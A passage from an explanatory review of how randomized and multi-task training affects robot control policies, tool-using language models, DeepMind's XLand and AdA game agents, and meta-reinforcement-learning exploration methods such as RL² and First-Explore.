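These results come from one robot at moderate speeds. The tests counted a policy as successful if it stayed upright for 10 seconds, even if it followed its commands badly, and they didn't vary the floor's friction. Policies trained without randomization failed almost completely on the puck-pushing arm and OpenAI's hand, and Xie and colleagues expect that running, jumping and other robots may need more of it. Their results still support checking the sensors and the motor control before widening the training range.

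### Reducing the cost

The most direct remedy, already used in many robot-hand projects, is to measure the machine first and randomize only what remains uncertain. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends this for tasks that need precision, and also advises engineers to test policies both under nominal conditions and with settings left out of training. Many studies skip the nominal test, so they can't detect a loss of precision. Muratore and colleagues suggest using the precision of the real measurements to guide how much sensor noise to add, because too little is pointless and too much makes learning fail.

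EPOpt can also adjust its range of simulator settings as the policy runs on the target robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this with a hopping robot whose mass and friction were far from the middle of the initial range. After each run on the target robot, the algorithm gives more weight to settings that predict the observed movement well, then trains the policy again. After five runs, the robot could hop for a whole episode without falling, and after 11 the policy performed well. Ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 runs on the target robot to do as well. However, the target was also a simulation, so some setting could match it exactly, which is not true of a physical robot.

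Narrowing a range without such data can backfire. In the humanoid study, training on the narrow range produced the largest error, even though the narrow and wider ranges were centered on the same friction and mass values.

Another option is to keep normal conditions common in training. Cha and colleagues replaced most of their randomized parameters with a small random network that disturbs the joints and differs in every episode, much like the one OpenAI used for the Rubik's cube. Half of the simulated robots trained without these disturbances. Under normal conditions, the new policy's error in forward speed was 0.134 m/s, compared with 0.201 m/s for a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization. When the researchers varied conditions more widely than in the randomized training, the new policy succeeded in 98.4% of episodes and the ordinary one in 89.5%.

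The physical robot gave similar results. On a laboratory floor the methods did about equally well, but with extra weight and on a soft gym mat, all the policies trained with ordinary randomization fell, while all those trained with the new method kept walking. Evidently, making a policy more robust doesn't have to reduce its performance under normal conditions. But the new method changed both the kind of disturbance and the share of undisturbed robots, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

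Memory can remove the need to hedge. If the delivery robot could recognize the floor immediately, it would run on dry floors, take short steps on wet ones and shuffle on ice. It would average 95.6, score 56 in the worst tenth of cases and 40 in the worst case, and have zero regret. No single gait beats it on any of the four objectives, so the choice of objective would hardly matter.

Real robots need time to recognize their conditions, and they make mistakes. Still, the four-legged robot of Kumar and colleagues regained most of the performance it had lost to hidden conditions. Memory doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Cha and colleagues' humanoid policies had a recurrent network, but those trained on the widest randomization range were still less accurate than those trained on the middle one.

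Engineers can also leave part of the control to a conventional method. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) did this in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* to reduce vibration in a car's powertrain, the parts that carry the motor's force to the wheels. A controller designed for the nominal system provides the basic signal, and a policy trained with randomization adds a correction of limited size.

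Yonezawa and colleagues expect this to make the policy less conservative, because it no longer has to provide good nominal performance by itself. In simulation, the combination performed more consistently than either part alone, and it also worked on a physical test bench without further tuning. These results are only indirect evidence of less caution, because consistent performance isn't necessarily good nominal performance.

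### Language models that use tools

Language models that operate software face a similar question, since training on faulty inputs might make them worse at ordinary requests. The researchers behind *AgentRobustBench* tested this with a small model of 3 billion parameters. They trained two versions by reinforcement learning and compared them with a public version trained by the same method on about 4,000 clean examples. In one of the new versions, about half of the examples contained typos, duplicate tools, misleading tool descriptions or similar faults. In the other, all of them did. The results were:

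| Training examples | Clean tasks solved, out of 199 | Accuracy on faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 127 (63.8%) | 40.4% |
| About half faulty | 131 (65.8%) | 46.1% |
| All faulty | 128 (64.3%) | 46.3% |

The two randomized versions solved one and four more clean tasks than the clean-trained version, so there is no sign that randomization lowered accuracy on clean tasks. But each accuracy on clean tasks has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The abstract describes the version trained only on faulty examples as retaining "roughly three-quarters of clean accuracy". This figure compares that version's accuracy on faulty tasks with its own accuracy on clean ones, so it doesn't show that the training lowered clean accuracy.

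Randomization also made the model less hesitant. In some test tasks, the model's first attempt to use a tool returned an error, such as a timeout, and it had to try again. None of the training examples included such errors. The version trained on clean examples failed 808 of these tasks, giving up without another attempt in 380 and making a wrong attempt in 428. The version trained only on faulty examples failed 702. It gave up in about 240 and made a wrong attempt in about 462, so it solved more tasks mainly by giving up less often.

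One possible reason for the lack of caution is that many of the faults are visible in the text. A model that can detect a typo or a suspicious tool description can respond to it directly, so it has less need for one compromise behavior for all cases.

The scoring is another likely reason. The benchmark gives no credit for either a wrong attempt or giving up, so there is no penalty for trying again. The robot hand in the earlier example, by contrast, lost 20 points for dropping the cube. In real use, a wrong attempt might delete a file, and repeating a payment after a timeout might charge a customer twice. If training penalized such mistakes, the same faulty examples could make a model more hesitant, and it might then refuse some ordinary requests too.

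## What did XLand agents learn from randomized games?

XLand agents learned to find, carry and arrange objects in games they had never played, and to keep moving things until they recognized that they had reached their goal. DeepMind's researchers describe this as experimentation. The evidence fits about equally well with a simpler description, that the agents move objects around when they are stuck and stop when they recognize success.

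The robots described so far mostly practiced one task under varying physics. XLand instead keeps the laws of motion, the controls and the gadgets the same in every episode and changes the layout, the goals and the other players.

### Worlds, goals and other players

XLand, the setting of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, is a 3D game for one to three players, each with a first-person view. A world has floors at several heights, usually joined by ramps, and contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Players can pick up objects, and each has one gadget. The freezing gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget makes an object or a player vanish for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

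Goals combine four relations (near, on, see and hold) and their opposites. "Near" means within one meter. Applied to the players, objects and floors, these relations give 212 basic conditions, such as "the black cube is on the orange floor". A goal has one or more options, and a player has to meet only one of them. Each option is a list of conditions that must all be true at once. For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow sphere, or to see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow sphere.

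Write $\phi_{ij}(s)$ for condition $j$ of option $i$, which equals 1 if it holds in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward at each step is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only if all of them hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option has all its conditions met. The agent therefore earns 1 point for each step in which its goal holds, up to 900 in an episode. With three options of three conditions each, there are more than $10^{18}$ different goals.

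The agent receives its own goal as an input, but not the other players' goals. It never observes its reward, which is used only to adjust the network's weights during training. To determine whether it has succeeded, it has to compare its goal with what it observes and what it remembers from earlier in the episode.

To help the agent learn to make this comparison, the researchers also trained its network to predict which conditions in its goal currently held, with the simulator supplying the correct answers. After training, they could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. The agent's ability to recognize success, which is central to the behavior described below, therefore came partly from this extra training and not from varied games alone.

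### Choosing the training tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training a given agent, because it either masters them already or never scores. DeepMind's researchers therefore tested each candidate task before using it. The current agent played 10 episodes, and so did a policy that acts at random. The task entered training only if it passed three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task isn't too easy.
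2. The agent usually beats random play, so the task isn't too hard.
3. Random play scores badly, so the agent can't earn much by luck.

Here is how the filter works with one set of thresholds that the researchers give as examples. The agent must never score above 450, it must beat random play by more than 2 points in all 10 episodes, and random play must average less than 5. The tasks and scores are invented:

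| Candidate task | Random play, average | Agent, lowest to highest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the sphere beside you | 310 | 880 to 900 | Rejected, pays by luck |
| See the yellow cube | 3 | 500 to 700 | Rejected, too easy |
| Hold the sphere on the upper floor | 0 | 12 to 240 | Accepted |
| Make your rival hold the black cube | 0 | 0 to 0 | Rejected, too hard |

As the agent improves, old tasks become too easy and new ones become possible. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization also raised difficulty as the agent improved, but it widened the ranges of the simulation's parameters, whereas this filter selects a small, changing subset of a huge fixed set of tasks.

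Removing only the filter cut agents' score on the harder test games by about 65% in one comparison, where the agents trained for 20 billion steps and began by imitating an earlier agent. In another comparison, agents that started from scratch, with neither the filter nor the special exploration reward described below, learned no meaningful behavior, so varied games alone were evidently not enough.

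The filter probably also affected what the agents learned. It discarded tasks in which the starting arrangement already gives a reward and random movements rarely disrupt that arrangement. The researchers also found that the number of conditions an agent had to change before it could get any reward gradually rose during training. The agents therefore practiced more and more in games where leaving things alone brought no reward, which is a good way to teach a habit of moving things.

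### Five generations

Each generation was a group of agents training in parallel, each with its own filter thresholds. The researchers periodically compared two agents on easy and hard games. If one did at least as well throughout and clearly better overall, they copied its network and thresholds over the other's, then slightly changed some of the copied settings.

A new generation started with fresh networks. For the first 4 billion steps, its agents learned partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent. After that, they learned from reward alone. The best agents of all earlier generations also joined the pool of opponents and partners. Restarting this way seems to help in itself. The researchers kept the fourth generation running for comparison, and the fifth overtook it after the same amount of further training.

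DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, about 850 years of play, on 3.4 million tasks made from roughly 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That is an average of about 65 episodes per task.

### Reaching a goal and undoing it

For the first two generations, the researchers replaced the ordinary reward with one they call *self reward-play*. The agent earns a point for reaching its goal, then a point for undoing it, then a point for reaching it again. In symbols, the reward is

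$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward. If the goal is to hold a purple sphere, the agent earns a point when it picks the sphere up and another when it drops it. Nothing after the next change counts toward the current decision, so the agent learns to bring that change about quickly.

The researchers reason that ordinary reward discourages an agent from touching anything. Since the agent can't see its reward, the current arrangement of objects might already be earning reward, and moving an object might end that reward.

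This is another case of hedging against a hidden condition. Suppose an untrained agent has a 10% chance of being in a rewarding state, and that if it interferes, the new state is rewarding only 2% of the time because the agent is clumsy. It does better by leaving things alone, but then it never gets the practice that would make its interference useful. Self reward-play avoids this problem because it rewards a change in either direction.

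The drawback is that the agent has no reason to stay in a rewarding state. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its scores were often low, so the remaining three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

For two generations, the researchers directly rewarded agents for changing things, and every later generation began by imitating its predecessor, so some of the final agent's readiness to move objects around may come from this early reward rather than from the variety of games. The researchers showed that self reward-play helps agents score on more tasks, but they didn't test whether an agent trained without it would behave differently when stuck.

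### Results on new games

The test set consisted of 11,746 tasks. The researchers kept its games and worlds out of training, including copies of the games with the colors swapped. They scored agents relative to the best combination of reference agents on each game, so a score of 100% matches that combination and a better agent can exceed it:

| Best agent after | Tasks with some reward | Score at the 10th percentile | Median score |
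|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

"Some reward" is a low standard, since one rewarding step out of 900 is enough. The 10th percentile is more informative because it means the final agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on 90% of the games.

In some of the remaining 5% of tasks, the agent had to make another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In the others, a physics bug had put an object the agent needed out of reach. The researchers think people couldn't solve these tasks either.

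The agent did worse on 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand. It scored on 36 of them, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, but never on the other six. The abstract's claim that the agent scores in every level a human could solve is therefore true only of the automatically generated tests.

Some of the new games were also partly familiar. Hide and seek never occurred in training, but training did include games where one player had the seeker's goal of seeing the other player and the other had a goal other than hiding.

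In one task, the agent had to build a ramp to get past a chasm, but it fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place from which a player couldn't escape, so training had given the agent no reason to be careful near an edge. The theoretical guarantees of Chen and colleagues also exclude irreversible mistakes, and this failure shows how an agent trained without them can go wrong if the real world contains them.

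In another task, the agent had to lead another player to a certain floor. That player always followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never did. Most training tasks of this kind were probably impossible, and the filter would have rejected them because the agent never scored. After about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, though, the agent consistently led the other player to the floor.

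### Four episodes and a hilltop

The researchers describe three episodes in detail, including one that illustrates changing plans. In that episode, the agent can meet its goal in any of three ways. One is to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. The agent sees both, so it picks up the pyramid. About 2.5 seconds later, it sees a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid near the sphere would also meet the goal, and the network's predicted reward for this option jumps. The agent takes the pyramid to the sphere instead.

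The designers built much of the agents' ability to change plans into the network, which predicts a value for each option separately and can shift its attention to whichever looks best. In *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a detailed explanation on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn argues that this design makes the change of plan "much, much less impressive".

In the ramp episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor. No ramp leads there, although training worlds always had a way up. The agent circles the block and starts throwing objects around. About five seconds in, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab in place, sees the pyramid beyond it, and walks up to reach the pyramid.

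The cube episode takes place in an open room with three cubes. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple one but not near each other, so the solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first pushes all three together. At about 10 seconds it looks at the result, in which the black and yellow cubes are too close, and then reshuffles the cubes repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it reaches a correct arrangement by chance, looks at it and stops.

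In king of the hill, the agent plays against a rival and earns reward only while it stands alone at the top. The best agents of the fourth and fifth generations both stayed there once they arrived and pushed the rival away whenever it came near. The fourth-generation agent, unlike the fifth, sometimes got stuck in a loop on the way up. Since the goal requires being alone at the top, pushing the rival off is just a good way to play this game.

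A fourth episode shows how tactics improved between generations. The agent earns reward while it isn't holding a sphere and the sphere isn't touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, earning a little reward as it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

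### Experiment or habit?

DeepMind selected these episodes and doesn't report how often each behavior occurs. It does show agents reaching the purple pyramid in several different ways, so the ramp wasn't just the result of a single lucky throw. The company also says that the behaviors "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently.

Although an agent built a ramp successfully in one episode, the final agent never scored on "Tool Use Climb 1", a hand-made task in which it must use objects to reach a higher floor. 1a3orn thinks this task needs several ramps, which would explain the difference, since the researchers report that agents fail when they have to build more than one. But the task's short description would also fit the successful episode.

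The researchers write that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or it may just have a habit of increasing disorder when it doesn't know what to do. Freezing the slab at the right moment is harder to explain as a habit, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew how often agents freeze objects in useless positions.

An experiment could reveal little in the cube episode, because the agent knows its goal, the physics never changes, and the cubes are in plain view. An agent that moved the cubes at random and checked each result would behave in much the same way. The checking counts as gathering information, since looking at the cubes earns no reward but lets the agent decide whether to continue. To show that the reshuffling was also an experiment, researchers would need evidence that the agent learned from failed arrangements, for example that it needed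 fewer attempts than an agent moving cubes at random, or that it avoided repeating arrangements.

Another test gives some reason to doubt that the agent accumulates useful knowledge during an episode. In 500 simple games, the researchers gave the agent one goal for a minute and then switched to another. For comparison, they also ran the test with the agent's memory erased at the switch. The agent scored almost exactly the same either way. This shows robustness to a change of goal, as the researchers say, but it also means that the intact agent's minute in that world apparently didn't help it reach the new goal. By contrast, erasing the memory of OpenAI's robot hand clearly slowed its next flip. The XLand games had only one condition each, though, so perhaps there was little worth remembering.

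The task in which another player follows the agent is the clearest case where experimenting would have helped the agent. It can't see the other player's goal, so it would have to move and watch what happens to discover that it is being followed. The researchers state plainly that it doesn't do this. They also describe agents seeking out other players to see what they are doing, whatever the agents' own goal. This would be a simple form of information gathering, but the researchers give no measurements of it.

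Training gave the agent little incentive to investigate for long. It discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 40 seconds away was worth about 5% of an immediate one, a far smaller share than in OpenAI's training. Each episode was also a single attempt, so the agent had less time to use what it learned from an experiment than DeepMind's later agent AdA, whose memory lasts across several trials.

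### Thirteen versions of one agent

The researchers also studied how behavior toward other players changed during training. They saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent, one every 10 billion steps, and ran 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 possible pairings. None of these copies had trained against each other. In hide and seek, later copies were better at both hiding and seeking.

In a game about avoiding conflict, one player can score by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on the orange floor, while its rival needs the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres are equally far away, so the only reason to prefer the purple one is to stay out of the rival's way. As training went on, the agent chose the purple sphere more often. It scored about as well against copies of itself as it had earlier in training, while early versions of the agent scored lower the more training their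 rivals had.

This result is weaker than it looks because all the episodes took place in a single world. A growing preference for purple spheres, or for whatever lay on that side of the room, would produce the same trend. The agent also couldn't see its rival's goal, so it could deliberately avoid a conflict only after watching the rival move. Running the game again with a rival that needs the purple sphere would show whether the agent responds to the rival, but the researchers don't describe doing this.

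They also built a version of chicken, a standard game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate:

| | Other cooperates | Other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 for each | 1 for you, 2 for the other |
| You dominate | 2 for you, 1 for the other | 0 for each |

The agent cooperated more with a copy of itself as training went on, but it tended to dominate much earlier versions. The researchers suggest that cooperation may need two capable players.

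But a player in XLand can earn at most 1 point per step. The 2 in the table stands for two different ways of satisfying the goal, not for twice the reward. A player that dominates therefore earns no more per step than one that cooperates, and it earns nothing if the other player also tries to dominate. So the rise in cooperation may mean only that agents learned the safer way to score. It is poor evidence that training on varied games makes agents cooperate when cooperating means giving up reward.

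### How AI safety commentators responded

Writers on AI safety disagreed about how important the result was, and much of the disagreement was about how far the agents' abilities would extend. In *DeepMind*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, Kokotajlo called the result the GPT-1 of goal-directed agents, after the modest forerunner of OpenAI's later language models. He expected two more papers and much more computing power to produce the equivalent of GPT-3, and this frightened him.

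A commenter on Kokotajlo's post replied that the physics never changed, that the goals used only simple logic, and that in some episodes the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random. The commenter added that recognizing success is easier than planning for it. Another commenter defended trial and error as a strategy that is fairly hard for such agents to learn, because the agent has to apply it to the right objects, use it only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as something works.

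That defense seems right, and it fits the cube episode. A habit like this can be useful in many games even if it isn't strictly experimentation.

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own views, was more skeptical about transfer. In *Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, he suggested, as a rough rule, that a trained network can handle new values of a feature only if that feature varied in training. An agent trained only to go to yellow pyramids may fail with blue ones. He predicted that XLand agents would fail at goals their training language couldn't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", and would not work outside XLand. He thought they had learned strategies that work across one class of games rather than general problem-solving strategies.

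The XLand agents' failures mostly support Shah's rule. Training varied the layout but never included an inescapable pit, and the agents walked into one. The improvised ramp is a partial exception, because every training world already had a way up. But the agents had handled and frozen objects in many other games, so only the combination was new.

1a3orn also objected that teaching the network to predict which conditions hold "feels like cheating", because it would be impossible with a richer language for goals. Another objection was that the task filter gets the agent to a first reward when rewards are rare, which curiosity would do in a more intelligent agent. Even so, 1a3orn expected further progress from training the same kind of agent on a larger scale. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner's *Proposal* suggests measuring this directly, by studying how an agent's ability to generalize changes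 with the complexity of its problems.

### Later game agents

Later projects have removed some of the limits that these commentators pointed out. XLand kept its physics and controls fixed, but *IPR-1* (2026) uses more than 1,000 games that differ in appearance, controls, physics and cause-and-effect rules. *IPR-1* notes that agents trained on one environment at a time usually fail when games differ in these ways, which agrees with Shah's rule. SIMA and SIMA-2, also described in *IPR-1*, play many different 3D games and follow instructions in ordinary language, so users don't have to write goals as lists of conditions.

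These projects make it more plausible that one agent can handle very different games, but they are less useful for isolating the effect of varied training. The IPR-1 agent builds on a vision-language model, a network that learned about images and text before it played any game. If such an agent tests an unfamiliar object before using it, it may have learned to do so from that earlier training. XLand's agents started with random weights and no human examples, so whatever they learned came from the games, the reward and the extra help their designers gave them.

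## When does training on many tasks produce experimentation?

Training on many tasks can teach an agent to experiment if the agent remembers what it finds out and has enough time left to use it. But standard training often fails when experimenting means giving up an immediate reward, because the agent learns to avoid the experiment before it has learned to use the result.

### Several trials, one memory

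The usual method is meta-reinforcement learning. Two groups published its standard form in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²* (2016), and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). It works like this:

1. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a new world.
2. The agent makes a first attempt, or trial. Besides the usual observations, its network receives its own last action and the reward that followed.
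3. When the trial ends, the simulator returns the world to a starting state, but the network keeps its memory.
4. After $n$ trials, the simulator erases the memory and draws another world.

(Duan and colleagues use the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) If $G_i$ is the reward from trial $i$, and we ignore the discount on later rewards, training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right]$$

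As in the cube-gripping example, an agent can do better overall by using its first trial to gather information, if enough trials follow. The trained network's weights stay fixed within an episode, so it acts as a second, faster learning algorithm that learns only through its memory. When Wang and colleagues stopped giving the network its rewards as input, it did no better than chance.

Duan and colleagues trained an agent with the method on small random mazes, with two trials per maze. The agent lost a little reward at every step until it reached a hidden target. In new mazes, its successful searches took 52 steps on average in the first trial and 39 in the second, when it usually remembered where the target was. The average did not improve in further trials, which the agent had never practiced, and settled at about 43 steps.

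*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if training reaches its optimum, the network behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy, which gives up reward for information exactly when the information is worth more than the reward. Training may not reach that optimum.

Researchers often study experimentation with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. The agent faces several arms with unknown average payouts and has a limited number of pulls. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, an agent trained by Duan and colleagues earned 83.5 on average, about the same as the Gittins index (82.8), a method provably optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the network was capable of the better strategy, but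 reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

The clearest early case of experimentation comes from a bandit problem that Wang and colleagues designed, with 11 arms and five pulls per episode. One of the first 10 arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, and which arm pays 5 varies between episodes. The 11th arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the good arm, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 pays 5.

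On the first pull, the 11th arm pays 0.55 on average, and a random choice among the others pays 1.4. But over five pulls, an agent that pulls the 11th arm once and then the good arm four times earns 20.55 on average, while one that tries the ordinary arms in turn until it finds the good one earns 11. The 11th arm never pays more than the others, so the first pull is useful only because it reveals which arm is good. The trained agent pulled the 11th arm first and then went straight to the good arm.

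The informative arm was in the same place in every episode, though, so the agent had to learn only one specific test, not how to investigate something unfamiliar. How an agent learns to find things out depends on the environments it trained in. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on arms with linked payouts did worse when the payouts were independent.

### AdA and hidden rules

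Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), applied meta-reinforcement learning to a far larger set of tasks. Their agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), plays in a new version of XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The game can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to discover which objects to combine, and how.

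This gives the agent something to find out, unlike the 2021 cube-shuffling game. AdA also observes its reward, which the 2021 agents didn't.

The new XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Bauer and colleagues drew AdA's training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Each training episode had one to six trials of the same task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

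An invented example shows why memory is useful here. Suppose there are three objects, only one of the three possible pairs produces what the agent needs, and combining a wrong pair ruins the trial. An agent that forgets its failures succeeds a third of the time in every trial. One that remembers them succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third, so over three trials it averages two successes instead of one. It also gives up no reward to get the information, because all three pairs look equally promising at first. Learning to experiment this way is much easier than learning to give up reward for information, as the 11-arm problem requires.

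Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks and compared its reward in the last trial with that of a copy trained further on those tasks. AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, and the second trial made a particularly large difference. With only one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't make its first attempts worse.

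The researchers then gave 30 hand-made tasks to AdA and to people who had learned to play the game. Both improved with more trials. On most tasks, AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the human players', especially over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence about speed of improvement than about skill. AdA failed one task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another. Its training had almost never included such a situation. People failed a different task that AdA solved, probably because the task required very precise control.

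In one of the hand-made tasks, "Wrong Pair Disappears", the agent has to combine the right objects, and a wrong choice can lead to a dead end. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and reached either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly. With eight, it did nearly as well on its last trial as the copy trained on the test tasks.

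Bauer and colleagues call this "hypothesis-driven exploration". Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, define the term as forming hypotheses and then choosing the actions most likely to distinguish them. AdA's improvement shows that it remembers and uses what happened, but not that it chooses its actions for what they will reveal. An agent that tries any pair it hasn't yet ruled out would improve in the same way. To test whether AdA does more than this, researchers could offer it a combination that can't achieve the goal but would reveal which of the others will.

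AdA can also use information it didn't gather. In one test, a skilled agent controlled the first trial while AdA only watched from the demonstrator's point of view. AdA then did better in all the later trials than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the demonstrator. Using information and looking for it are therefore partly separate skills, and good scores in later trials could come mostly from using information.

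### What AdA needed

Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to see what AdA's adaptation depends on. They trained only one agent per version, but report that results varied little between training runs.

The type of memory had the clearest effect. AdA uses a transformer, whose attention mechanism can retrieve stored records of earlier moments. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size, which has to compress everything that has happened into its current state, failed to adapt in these tasks. Adding attention to the recurrent network made up most of the difference.

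Agents also did much better when an algorithm selected their training tasks than when the tasks were drawn evenly from the pool. The better of two selection methods kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most left to gain in its last trial. The agent had not mastered these tasks even after several attempts, so the method directed practice toward learning across trials. Its advantage was largest when the agent had many trials.

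Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also scored higher than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the extra variety. A network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch, but did better when it spent the first 4 billion steps learning to imitate a smaller trained agent.

Finally, the agent needed practice with enough trials. Agents trained on episodes of at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues raised the training maximum to 24 trials and made the memory four times as long, the agents kept improving over episodes of more than half an hour. Raising the number of trials alone also helped, but lengthening the memory alone didn't, so an agent apparently has to practice long episodes before it can use a longer memory.

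### When finding out costs reward

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, showed that meta-reinforcement learning can fail on problems far simpler than AdA's, including a bandit problem with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. Each of the other nine has an average payout drawn at the start of the episode from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds noise.

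An agent that always pulls the first arm earns 50. If it tries the other nine once each, those pulls earn about 0 in total, but the best of the nine averages 1.49 per pull. Without noise, staying with that arm for the remaining 91 pulls would earn about 135. Exploring is therefore better, but only if the agent can use what it finds.

At the start of training, the agent pulls arms at random and doesn't return to a good one. Suppose it has tried all nine unfamiliar arms, then pulls the best one a fraction $p$ of the time and a random arm otherwise. A random pull pays 0.05 on average, so exploring beats the safe arm only if

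$$91\,\left[1.49\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)\right] > 50$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.35. Below that level, exploring lowers the total reward, so training teaches the agent to pull the first arm. Once it does so all the time, it never gets the practice that would raise $p$.

Norman and Clune compared RL² with their own method and two standard bandit algorithms, and repeated the test with a first arm that pays 0. The average total rewards were:

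| Method | First arm pays 0.5 | First arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

This comparison isolates the cause well. RL² learned to explore when the first arm gave no reward, but mostly failed to when exploring meant giving up a safe reward, even though the best possible total is slightly higher in that case. With the safe reward, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50, so the fifth must have earned about 80.

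Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull a low-reward arm because the information it gained was worth much more relative to the reward it gave up. Pulling the informative arm earns 0.85 less on average than a random choice among the ordinary arms, while each later pull of the good arm earns 3.6 more. With the discount they used, the agent needs to act on the information only about 10% of the time to earn more overall. They also gave it a bonus for unpredictable choices, which started high and shrank to zero, so it would have kept pulling the informative arm while learning what the payout meant.

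A shrinking bonus isn't always enough. Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states early in training, and VariBAD, which learns to estimate what kind of world it is in. They used a dark 9-by-9 grid containing eight objects, each worth between −4 and 2 points. The agent has 10 trials of nine steps each and sees only its own coordinates. An unknown object is worth −1 point on average. A third of the objects are worth returning to, and these give an average of 1 point per visit. Trying a new object therefore raises the agent's expected total only if it could return to a good one in more than three later trials.

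First-Explore averaged 2.0 points over the 10 trials, RL² and VariBAD 0.2, and HyperX −0.2. RL² and VariBAD learned to barely move. HyperX explored a little at first but didn't use what it found, and training it for 10 times as long made no difference. When no object had a negative value, all three standard methods moved around and scored between 7.2 and 9.6, compared with 11.1 for First-Explore. In a more complex maze, where 70% of the goals were traps, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place.

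Training had settled on a poor solution when these agents stayed still in a room full of traps. Their caution looked like hedging, but they had a memory and enough trials to make exploring worthwhile, so it wasn't the best response to uncertainty. Training sometimes settles on a poor solution with robots that train on randomized physics, too.

First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies, one to explore and one to earn as much as possible in the current trial. Training favors exploratory trials after which the second policy earns more than it has so far. Early losses don't count against the exploring policy, so they can't train it to stop exploring. After training, the designers test how many exploratory trials give the highest total reward, then use that number.

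Norman and Clune point out that this is also a safety problem. A cooking robot with such a policy might try something that damages the kitchen or endangers people, since penalties have little effect on how it explores. They suggest adding a separate penalty for unsafe actions. First-Explore rewards informative behavior directly, so its success doesn't show that varied tasks alone lead to experiments that sacrifice reward.

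Norman and Clune suspect that AdA would struggle with such problems too. They say AdA always tries to maximize its reward in the current trial, so its good results may depend on tasks that don't require giving up immediate reward. They didn't test this. Combining objects to see what happens is consistent with their explanation, because any attempt might succeed immediately.

### Language models

Language models know a great deal before this kind of training begins, but this doesn't make them good at exploring. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues note in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) that earlier work found models could do badly even at bandit problems. Their method, PAPRIKA, is meant to improve exploration by training a model on 10 groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and customer service.

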